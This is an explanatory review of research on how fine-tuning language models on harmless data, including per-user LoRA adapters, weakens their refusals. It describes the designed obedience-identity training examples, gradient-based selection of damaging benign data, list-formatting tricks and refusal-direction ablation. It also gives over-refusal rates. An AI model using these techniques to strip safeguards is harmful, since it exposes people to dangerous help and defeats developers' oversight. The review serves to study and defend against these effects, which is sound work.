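# How fine-tuning a language model on one person's harmless data weakens its refusals

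## Refusals, fine-tuning and adapters trained for one person

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as for instructions on robbing a bank. Other people can then train the model further on their own data. Since 2023 researchers have known that this further training can weaken the refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. Such training is becoming easier to do on a single person's emails, chats or documents.

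*Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) presents an email assistant that drafts replies in the user's style on the user's own computer. A language model first writes a short instruction for each email the user has sent, and the assistant then learns to produce the email from the instruction. Training usually takes under an hour, and 75 to 100 emails are enough for most of the effect. In a small test, people who knew the user found 28% of the assistant's emails suspicious, compared with 24% of the genuine ones.

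The team evaluated phrasing, style, knowledge of the user and general knowledge. The personalised models kept over 98% of the original model's score on general knowledge. Those benchmarks test reasoning and factual recall, and a model can keep both while it starts to answer requests it used to refuse, so a user who relies on the score could miss the change. Someone training such an assistant at home is even less likely to check its refusals, because they wanted it to write emails and the emails look right.

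### How a chat model learns to refuse

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to help with a request. Language models first learn to continue text, and they learn to refuse later, during the training that turns them into assistants. An aligned model is a chat model as its developer released it, already trained to refuse harmful requests.

The first stage of refusal training is usually supervised. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to produce the refusal, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. Preference training follows, using comparisons between answers to the same request to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

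In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used an open recipe to train several open models in two stages. The first was supervised training on refusals and harmless answers, mixed with general instruction data. The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already had its developer's safety training. In tests across many languages, it gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of harmful requests before the supervised stage and 1.7% after it, but its refusals of harmless requests with similar wording rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. The preference stage lowered those refusals to 5.3%, with unsafe answers at 2.0%.

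Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system grades the answers a model tries. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is a safety score between 0 and 1 multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. The model can answer in full, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative. OpenAI adopted this scheme because a simple choice between complying and refusing had proved brittle. Its earlier model o3 refused a bluntly worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance, but supplied the calculations when the same question was phrased like an engineering exercise.

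All of these methods store refusal in the model's weights, alongside everything else it has learned. A provider may add separate filters around the model, but further training can change the model's own tendency to refuse. That tendency may also be fragile from the start. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that none met all three of their criteria: refusals should not depend on a few fragile components, should not reduce general capability, and should be correctable through small edits.

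Commercial providers usually align a model once and then let customers upload files for a second, lighter round of training, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing safety after fine-tuning. The providers do not repeat the expensive preference training afterwards, so they implicitly assume that the model's refusals will survive. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a school that turns an aligned model into a chatbot for its students, trusts the original safety training, and never notices that it has weakened. They suggest that the model may forget its earlier training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with the training for harmlessness.

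### What fine-tuning rewards

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each example has a prompt and a training target, the text the model is to produce. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, slightly simplified, fine-tuning looks for the change in weights Δθ that will

minimise Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, xᵢ for the prompt of example i (the system prompt together with the user's message), and aᵢ for its target. The quantity p is the probability that the model, with its new weights, gives to the target. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, so the cost of a whole email is the sum of the costs of its tokens. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and a token at 0.9 adds only 0.11.

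The training objective rewards the model for assigning high probability to the person's actual text, so every training step shifts probability toward that person's way of writing. In the *Panza* study, the model before fine-tuning opened one scheduling email with "I hope this email finds you well". The version fine-tuned on emails from a donor named David wrote "Hi," and went straight to the dates.

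The training loss sums only over the examples in the file, so it has no term for keeping earlier behaviour. Suppose the file holds 300 emails and no harmful requests, and training could produce either a model that still refuses to explain how to rob a bank or one that explains it. If both models reproduce the emails equally well, they have the same loss, and the objective does not favour the one that refuses.

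Fine-tuning on the emails does not necessarily weaken refusals. Training starts from the aligned weights and changes them in small steps, and a change that fits the emails may leave refusals unchanged. Refusals can even become more frequent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, includes a case in which ordinary fine-tuning on benign data (examples with no harmful request and no harmful answer) raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. The training objective does not determine what happens to refusals, so only testing the model can show whether they have weakened.

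### LoRA and the per-user adapter

Few people could afford to retrain and store every weight of a large model for their own use. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes personal training cheap. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the model and train a small addition to some of its weight matrices. Where the original computes Wx from an input x, the adapted model computes

Wx + BAx

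If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The shared dimension r, called the rank, sets the adapter's size. Training changes only A and B.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with several billion parameters, holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A and B each have 4096 × 8 = 32,768 weights, so training adjusts 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% of the original count. Doubling the rank doubles the number of trained weights. An adapter has a separate A and B for each matrix it covers, often only some of those in the attention layers, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it.

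B begins as a matrix of zeros, so before the first training step the adapted model behaves exactly like the aligned one. Removing the adapter after training restores the aligned model, including its refusals. While the adapter is in place, BAx is part of the calculation for every input, whether an email or a harmful request, so the model's behaviour can change even though its original weights are frozen.

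A per-user adapter is an adapter trained on, or generated from, one person's records. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave each user a separate LoRA adapter on top of a shared Llama-2-7B model. They first trained a task adapter on many people's records for a task such as tagging films, then trained each per-user adapter on one person's history.

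The second stage can now run on a phone. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for a three-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training on a history of 405 records took 1.74 hours and used about half a battery charge. They note that a model could learn to draft replies from the messages and emails on a phone, though their experiments used public histories of product reviews and film tags. When training runs entirely on the owner's device, no provider can test the result.

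### Testing refusals before and after training

To test how fine-tuning affects refusals, researchers put a fixed set of harmful requests to the aligned model, fine-tune it, and put the same requests to the new version. Because a set may contain hundreds of requests, another language model usually labels the answers. Harmful compliance, also called harmfulness rate or attack success rate, is the share of these requests that the model helps with.

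Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a large recent version of this test in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They gave each model 288 harmful requests from two public collections and allowed replies of up to 128 tokens. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative without the requested help), compliance and incoherent text, and only compliance counted towards the rate. For LoRA-trained models, a second judge from another model family agreed with the first on whether the model had complied in 98.7% of replies.

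Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined a test request for instructions on how to rob a bank. With an adapter trained for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, its reply began "1. Plan the heist". With an adapter given the same amount of training on school maths problems, it still declined. Both adapters had rank 16 and both datasets were harmless, so neither adapter size nor the mere fact of training explains the difference.

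A model's harmful compliance after fine-tuning needs to be compared with its rate before training. In the same study, the untouched Llama model complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests and the untouched Ministral-8B with 24.3%. A rate of 25% after fine-tuning would therefore mean much weaker refusals in Llama but almost no change in Ministral. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart in harmful compliance, and in one case 26 points apart, so a single run is weak evidence of a small change.

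Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 prohibited uses and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Their harmfulness rate counts only answers that scored 5, so it leaves out answers that help in part and score 4. Cao and colleagues count whatever the judge labels as compliance. The change in rate within one study, with the same judge and requests, is much better evidence than the absolute rate.

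Besides refusing harmful requests, a safety-trained model should decline to disclose private information, which is a different skill. Yuan and colleagues treat privacy as a separate policy category, under which a model must not help anyone find or reveal another person's private data. A request for a colleague's home address can be polite, and whether the model should answer depends on who is asking and why. This matters more for a model trained on someone's correspondence, because the address may be in the training data. A test built from requests about weapons and fraud would not show whether the model discloses such information.

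Models can also make the opposite error, over-refusal, which is turning down a harmless request. Xue and colleagues trace it to safety training, where the model learns to associate harmless wording in the harmful examples with refusal and then refuses other requests that contain it. A model that rarely complies with harmful requests can still over-refuse often. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in many languages, it gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts. Fine-tuning that lowers refusals overall may therefore remove some unwanted refusals along with those the developer intended, and a single refusal rate cannot separate the two.

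### The question and the available evidence

The central question is whether an adapter trained on one person's harmless records makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, by how much, and under what conditions. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of data. Cao and colleagues used five public training sets, none of which is a single person's archive: two of general instructions and one each of coding requests, maths problems and medical exam questions.

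Tan et al. and Geyko et al. trained adapters on individual users' histories. They measured how accurately the adapters predicted a user's choices and how closely the generated text matched the user's own, but not refusals. No published study appears to have measured refusals across a group of adapters, each trained on one real person's archive. For now, claims about how such adapters affect refusals are inferred from fine-tuning on public datasets, and how far they hold depends on how much a person's emails resemble those datasets as training material.

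*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) provides the closest direct result with personal content, though it involved no training. It tested assistants that store memories of a user and retrieve them into the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In most categories of harm, attacks succeeded more often against assistants with harmless memories than against the same models without any. The success rate rose most for systems that stored detailed episodes and least for one that kept more abstract memories.

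## Experiments showing that harmless training data lowers refusals

Much of the later research builds on experiments that Qi and colleagues published in October 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's training service, which let customers choose only the number of passes over their data. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, updating all of its weights with the officially recommended settings. They tested both models with their 330 harmful requests. The rates below count only the answers to which GPT-4 gave the worst score. They used the same system prompt before and after training, so it could not account for a change in the answers.

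### Designed data and ordinary data

The researchers wrote ten short training conversations designed to break refusals without looking harmful. In them, the model takes on a new identity whose main trait is obedience. In some, the model restates this identity. In others, it opens with a fixed promise to do as the user says, then answers an innocent request, such as one for something funny about cats. Neither OpenAI's moderation filter nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten.

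After ten passes over these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 87.3%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from 0% to 72.1% after five passes. The researchers kept the obedience prompt in place during the test and worded each harmful request to match the training examples. The prompt alone did not work on the models before fine-tuning, so the training was necessary, but the attackers also chose the test conditions. A person's email archive is unlikely to contain such examples, so these percentages are a poor guide to the effect of training on one.

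The same study also fine-tuned models on ordinary data. One pass over Alpaca raised harmful compliance from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. With Dolly, an instruction dataset from Databricks, the rates rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. The starting rates differ between datasets because each came with its own system prompt. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate also rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on instructions about images.

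Ordinary data therefore weakened refusals much less than the ten designed examples did. It also weakened them less than openly harmful data, ten examples of which led GPT-3.5 Turbo to give fully harmful answers to 88.8% of requests. Training on Alpaca still raised that model's rate of fully harmful answers from about one request in 18 to almost one in three. In both models, refusals were consistently easier to weaken for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

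### Which harmless examples do the most damage

A dataset's average effect can hide large differences between its examples. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless examples that weaken refusals most. They removed harmful requests and stock refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on only 100 of the remaining examples at a time. They used GPT-3.5 to score responses to 520 harmful requests, and they too counted only the responses with the worst score.

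One of their two selection methods uses gradients. The gradient of an example, g(z), describes how the training loss on that example responds to small changes in the model's weights. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. For a small learning rate η, a step on example z lowers the loss on another example z′ by about

η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Suppose z asks for party ideas and z′ is a harmful request with a full answer. A positive value means that learning to give the party ideas also makes the harmful answer more probable.

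He and colleagues scored each harmless example by

⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

Here g_harm is the average gradient for ten harmful requests paired with full answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests paired with safe answers. Training on a high-scoring example pushes the model towards the harmful answers and away from the safe ones. The team used only the first ten tokens of each answer, because those usually show whether a model will refuse. Their other method doesn't use gradients. It picks the harmless examples that produce internal states in the model most similar to those produced by harmful examples.

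| 100 training examples | Harmful compliance, Alpaca | Harmful compliance, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Chosen by internal state | 71.0% | 31.8% |

These are averages over five runs, and the model scored 0% before fine-tuning. Training on 100 openly harmful examples produced 65.8%, so the best harmless selection from Alpaca did at least as much damage as data that any filter should reject. The 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest gradient scores produced only 3.8%.

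The researchers noticed two formats among the selected examples, lists and maths. All the top Alpaca examples chosen by internal state had answers written as lists or bullet points. To test the effect of format alone, the researchers trained on 100 random list examples from Alpaca, which led to 39.4% harmful compliance. Training on 100 maths examples led to 56.3%. They then took the random examples that had given 13.0% and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, which raised harmful compliance to 55.5%.

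The rewriting experiment is the most informative of these because it changed only the presentation of the examples and kept their subject matter the same. A person checking the training data for dangerous content would find nothing to remove in either version. He et al. conjecture that list answers shift the opening words of a reply away from an apology and towards "1.", after which the model carries on with the answer. The experiment does not establish this explanation.

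The damaging examples also weakened other models. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on examples chosen using Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal states produced a harmful-response rate of 57.0%, against 25.9% for random examples. In Gemma-7B, the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%. The gap is narrower in Gemma-7B because random examples already did more harm.

Newer evidence suggests that removing a few bad examples would not solve the problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared random subsets of harmless data with subsets whose gradients conflicted most and least with safety. All of them weakened refusals to a comparable degree. In the worst case, training on 100 harmless examples raised a model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from near 0% to 85.7%. The researchers conclude that conflicting examples are enough to cause the damage but are not necessary for it.

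The two results conflict less than they appear to. The ranking by He et al. worked only when it included the safe answers (the g_safe term). Without them, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did at least as much damage as the highest-ranked ones, 53.1% against 46.6%. Some harmless examples are clearly worse than others for a given model, but a method for finding them can fail if its design changes slightly.

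### Instruction-style and task-style data

Alpaca and Dolly are instruction-style datasets of varied requests with direct, open-ended answers, but many people fine-tune for narrower tasks. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied task-style data, in which each question has a known correct answer, in *Do as I do (Safely)*. They trained Llama-2 7B on seven public datasets of true-or-false questions, multiple choice, sentence completion and school maths, using the usual format for each.

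Eiras and colleagues found that a well-meaning user was unlikely to end up with a harmful model by accident. The model still learned from the data. Its accuracy on the maths problems, for example, could rise from 19% to 30%. They attribute this to the structure of the data. Open-ended instructions may teach a model to prioritise following the request, whereas answering multiple-choice questions or completing sentences may not.

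Cao and colleagues tested this division on a much larger scale in November 2026, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For the main comparison, they trained LoRA adapters for seven of the models on each of five datasets, with three random seeds per dataset, which produced 105 versions. They produced 15 more by giving the same training to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. They produced the remaining 18 by retraining all the weights of two models on the instruction-style datasets.

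They classed a model as weakened if its harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, and 84 of the 138 versions met that threshold. Unlike Qi and colleagues, they counted even partial help as compliance.

Each dataset was used to train 21 LoRA versions, three for each of the seven main models. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions, Dolly in 18, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming requests, in 15. Harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points with Alpaca, 22 with Dolly and 15 with Code-Alpaca. In the other nine versions trained on these instruction-style datasets, it rose by 2 to 10 points, which was below the threshold for weakened refusals. The table shows the median result of the three runs for each model and dataset, as a percentage of the harmful requests. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MedQA is a set of medical exam questions.

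| Model | Before training | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 38.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 25.7 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 78.5 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 20.1 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 20.5 | 37.8 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 21.5 | 18.1 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
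| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The two columns on the right are the best evidence that instruction-style and task-style data have different effects. Fine-tuning on the maths and medical questions changed harmful compliance by only a few points in most models, and lowered it slightly in Gemma-3-12B.

OLMo-2-13B is the exception. Maths training raised its harmful compliance from 1.0% to between 24.3% and 35.8% across three seeds, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Maths raised compliance more than Code-Alpaca did, and about as much as Alpaca did. The effect of a dataset therefore also depends on the model.

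Of the three instruction-style datasets, Code-Alpaca weakened Ministral-8B's refusals the most, with one run reaching 91.7%, but it weakened those of Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B the least. Someone who tested only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about programming data.

### The disagreement over maths

Other studies found that training on maths weakens refusals in models where Cao and colleagues or Eiras and colleagues saw little effect. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random GSM8K problems, the model complied with 41.0% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate after training on random Alpaca examples. The standard deviation across runs was large, at 17.5 points. Training on the 100 problems that their gradient method ranked as safest still produced a compliance rate of 19.4%.

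*RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the same model in which Cao and colleagues measured 0.3% in all three runs after maths training.

Differences in the training recipe probably explain some of this. He and colleagues made five passes over 100 problems, whereas Cao and colleagues trained on 1,600. The judges also differed, but that seems unlikely to turn 0.3% into a substantial loss. No experiment has yet reproduced both outcomes by changing one setting at a time, so the cause is still uncertain.

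The distinction between instruction-style and task-style data predicts the outcome for nearly every model in the largest comparison, though it fails for some models and some training recipes.

### A study that found little average change

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, reached a milder conclusion. They found that about 48,000 of the roughly 50,000 adapters they could read on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, used LoRA. They compared LoRA with three less common methods that also freeze the original weights. IA³ learns a few sets of numbers that scale signals inside the model. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning learn artificial tokens, which the model receives along with the user's text.

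The team applied the four methods to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They trained on about 20,800 examples from each of two cleaned collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and UltraFeedback. Of the 264 models they trained, they dropped 29 that produced invalid output or could no longer hold a sensible conversation. They gave the remaining 235 the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label each answer as safe or unsafe. Their safety score is the percentage of safe answers, so a lower score means that a model complied with more harmful requests.

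The safety score fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant, but the effect varied by fine-tuning method. IA³ raised safety significantly, and LoRA tended to raise it too, though the result narrowly missed significance. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning lowered it. The four methods ranked in the same order when GPT-4.1 judged a subset of the answers instead.

The effect also depended on the base model. Only Gemma-7B's safety declined significantly across methods. Mistral-7B, which its developer released without any moderation mechanism, gave safe answers to only 55% of the requests before fine-tuning, and both LoRA and IA³ often raised that rate. Llama-3-8B started at 94% and hardly changed.

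The gain in Mistral-7B is not very surprising, because such a permissive model had plenty of room to improve and the training data consisted of carefully filtered answers. The result for Llama-3-8B is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Cao et al. found large losses in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and He et al. measured 25.9% harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B itself after training on just 100 random Alpaca examples.

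Adapter size does not seem to explain the difference. Taraghi and colleagues mostly used rank 4, while Cao and colleagues used rank 16, but in a follow-up test by Taraghi and colleagues, safety scores were no worse at rank 16. Learning rate could explain part of the difference, since most of Taraghi and colleagues' runs used one tenth of the rate Cao and colleagues chose. However, Taraghi and colleagues also tried a much higher rate and found no consistent difference in safety.

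The training data may matter more. ChatGPT wrote the conversations in UltraChat, and OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to refuse, so some of its answers may contain refusals or warnings that help a model trained on them to keep refusing. He and colleagues, by contrast, had removed stock refusals from their data before training. This explanation is a guess, since Taraghi and colleagues did not compare the same conversations with and without such answers.

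In both large studies, safety fell after fine-tuning on programming data. Taraghi and colleagues trained 96 further models on Code-Alpaca, and the overall safety score fell significantly, though the fall did not differ significantly from the change in matching runs on conversations. The LoRA and IA³ models again tended to stay closer to their starting point than the others.

The study also warns against relying on a single overall score. An adapter can leave that score almost unchanged and still make a model noticeably worse in one area. Safety dropped most for requests about fraud, adult content and child abuse, though the last two had been among the safest categories before training. Safety improved for malware, which Qi and colleagues had found to be one of the weak points.

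The milder result is encouraging for someone training on their own records, especially because it came from training on thousands of examples. But it is limited evidence for their case, because the training data was polished chatbot answers, which are very different from most people's emails.

### Does the effect belong to old or weakly aligned models?

The early experiments used models from 2023, so their results might reflect crude safety training, and better training might have since solved the problem. The comparison by Cao and colleagues tests this fairly for open models, because developers released all eight of its models in 2024 or 2025 and aligned them by several different methods.

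Weak alignment does not explain the loss of refusals, since the models that refused most reliably at the start did not lose the least. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training and with 34% to 59% after training on Alpaca. Gemma-3-12B rose from 7.3% to between 18% and 24%. Ministral-8B had the weakest refusals at the start, but its compliance rate rose about as much after Alpaca as that of Llama-3.1-8B. A low rate of harmful compliance before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how well a model's refusals will last.

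Larger models may be somewhat less affected. Within the Qwen3 family, the median rise after fine-tuning on Alpaca was about 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 20 for the 14-billion one and 14 for the 32-billion one. This is weak evidence that size matters, because the developer aligned the two smaller models by training them to imitate larger ones, but used supervised and reinforcement learning for the largest. The largest model still crossed the 10-point threshold in all nine of its runs on instruction-style data.

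The objection therefore fails for open models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are the ones most people could train themselves. It is stronger for the most capable commercial models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is evidence that a closed model can be affected, but it is very old, and the open-model results do not settle what would happen in far larger systems with much more safety training.

The effect of fine-tuning can be harder to measure in models that reason at length before they answer. Cao and colleagues tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but left it out of their main results. It already complied with 44% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. After training on instruction-style data, it almost stopped reasoning and answered directly, so the judges were scoring different kinds of responses before and after training. Comparing the two compliance rates therefore could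 not separate a change in the model's willingness to refuse from the loss of reasoning.

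## What changes inside a model whose refusals weaken

Two changes inside a model could lower its refusal rate. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. Repairing the model would require teaching it the distinction again in the first case, but only getting it to act on that distinction in the second. We can't determine which change occurred from the refusal rate alone, because both produce the same answers.

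Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as a possible cause in 2023 but did not test it. Cao and colleagues tested it on their 138 fine-tuned models by examining the models' internal states as well as their answers.

### Where harmfulness and refusal appear

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, which later layers build on. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers averaged a chat model's hidden states over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the hidden states made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

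*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this direction differs from the model's representation of harm. The paper compared hidden states at two positions in the input. The first is the last token of the user's request. The second is the last of the template tokens that chat software adds after the request to mark the start of the assistant's turn, where the model computes the first word of its answer. Hidden states at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply, while those at the end of the template clustered by whether the model refused.

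Zhao and colleagues then altered the model's hidden states for harmless requests and asked it whether each request could cause harm. Pushing the states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction can make a model refuse, but it generally left the answer at "No". A model's tendency to refuse can therefore change while its assessment of the request stays the same.

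### Testing the two explanations with frozen probes

Cao and colleagues studied the same two positions with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states. For every layer of each aligned model, they fitted one probe at the end of the request and another at the end of the template. They fitted the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and evaluated them on another 288 of each. On the aligned models, the probes at both positions separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

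They then froze the probes and applied them unchanged to every fine-tuned version of the same model. A new probe, fitted to the fine-tuned model, would only show that the distinction exists somewhere in the hidden states. A frozen probe shows whether it is still where it was before training. The researchers measured the separation between the two kinds of request as

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

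where the score is the probe's output for a request. Retention is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the aligned one, so a retention of 1 means that the frozen probe works as well as before.

At the end of the request, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, even those that complied with most harmful requests. If fine-tuning had made the versions lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, retention should have dropped there, most of all in the most compliant versions.

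At the end of the template, median retention was 0.38 in the versions whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the others. Scores for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while scores for harmless requests had stayed where they were. With the aligned model's cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened versions, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The more a version's harmful compliance had risen, the less separation it kept (rank correlation −0.87, where −1 means a perfectly reversed order).

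The table follows three requests through a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Alpaca. On the table's scale, 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones.

| Request | End of request, before → after | End of template, before → after | Answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complied |
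| Stealing personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refused |
| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declined with a warning |

The request for scraping tools still scored as harmful at the end of the request, but at the end of the template it scored like a harmless one, and the model complied. The score for the request about bacteria also moved most of the way toward harmless, but the model still declined, so the score indicates a tendency but does not determine whether the model refuses.

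### What the probes leave open

These results rule out a complete loss of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but they do not show that it is fully preserved. The two kinds of request came from different collections, which made them easier to separate. On requests from other collections, the weakened versions kept a median of 0.84 of the original separation at the end of the request and 0.46 at the end of the template.

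The probe at the end of the template largely tracks the model's inclination to refuse, so its drop is expected when a model refuses less. In the aligned models, this probe flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests worded to look harmful, which models often refuse by mistake. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of them. Its measure hardly moved when refusals weakened, which is more informative than the drop at the end of the template.

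Fine-tuning also changes the end of the template in ways unrelated to harm. Cao and colleagues' frozen probe for request length also lost separation there, keeping 0.58 in the weakened versions and 0.72 in the others.

A probe shows that a simple classifier can read some information from a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change at the end of the template causes the weaker refusals. In the runs they checked during training, versions that ended with weakened refusals had already lost about half the separation after 25 of the 200 steps, when harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. This timing is compatible with the change contributing to the weaker refusals, but a common cause could produce the same order of events.

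### A broken route from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that safety training builds a route from the model's internal recognition of harm to the words of a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the last part of that route but leaves the recognition intact. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on roughly 10,000 extra refusals, then updated all of its weights on only 100 Alpaca examples. GPT-4o mini judged 0% of the model's answers to harmful requests unsafe before the Alpaca training and 59.6% unsafe after it.

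They first measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in each part of the network. If λ is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, then moving the weights a small distance α in that direction changes the refusal behaviour by about

½ λ α²

After fine-tuning, λ was 11.2 times as high in one component of the last layer, while the same measurement for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Part of the larger rise may be a by-product of weaker refusals, because the measure uses the gradients for refusal answers. These gradients are small while the model gives those answers a high probability, and they tend to grow when that probability drops. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.1% to 47.2%.

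The researchers ran two further experiments on the first word of the answer. In one, they converted the hidden state at each layer into scores for possible next words, as though that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This fits the idea that the refusal signal survives but a stronger signal overrides it.

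In the other experiment, they copied hidden states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. A high figure is expected here, because the model does very little between its final layer and its choice of word, so copying that state almost determines the word. The disruption may begin much earlier. Cao and colleagues, who mostly trained LoRA adapters, found that the weakened and unweakened versions diverged between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

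If Guo and colleagues are right, refusals should be easy to restore, because the model would not have to relearn what is harmful. Ten safety examples did bring unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Even without further training, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version with much less extra safety training, it lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%.

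The effect of the opening phrase is weak evidence that any knowledge of harm survived fine-tuning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested similar phrases on base models, which have had no safety training. Starting the base Llama-2-7B's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model trained on enough ordinary text will usually continue a refusal that has begun. Recovery from ten examples is stronger evidence, though it would help to know what the same ten examples do to a base model.

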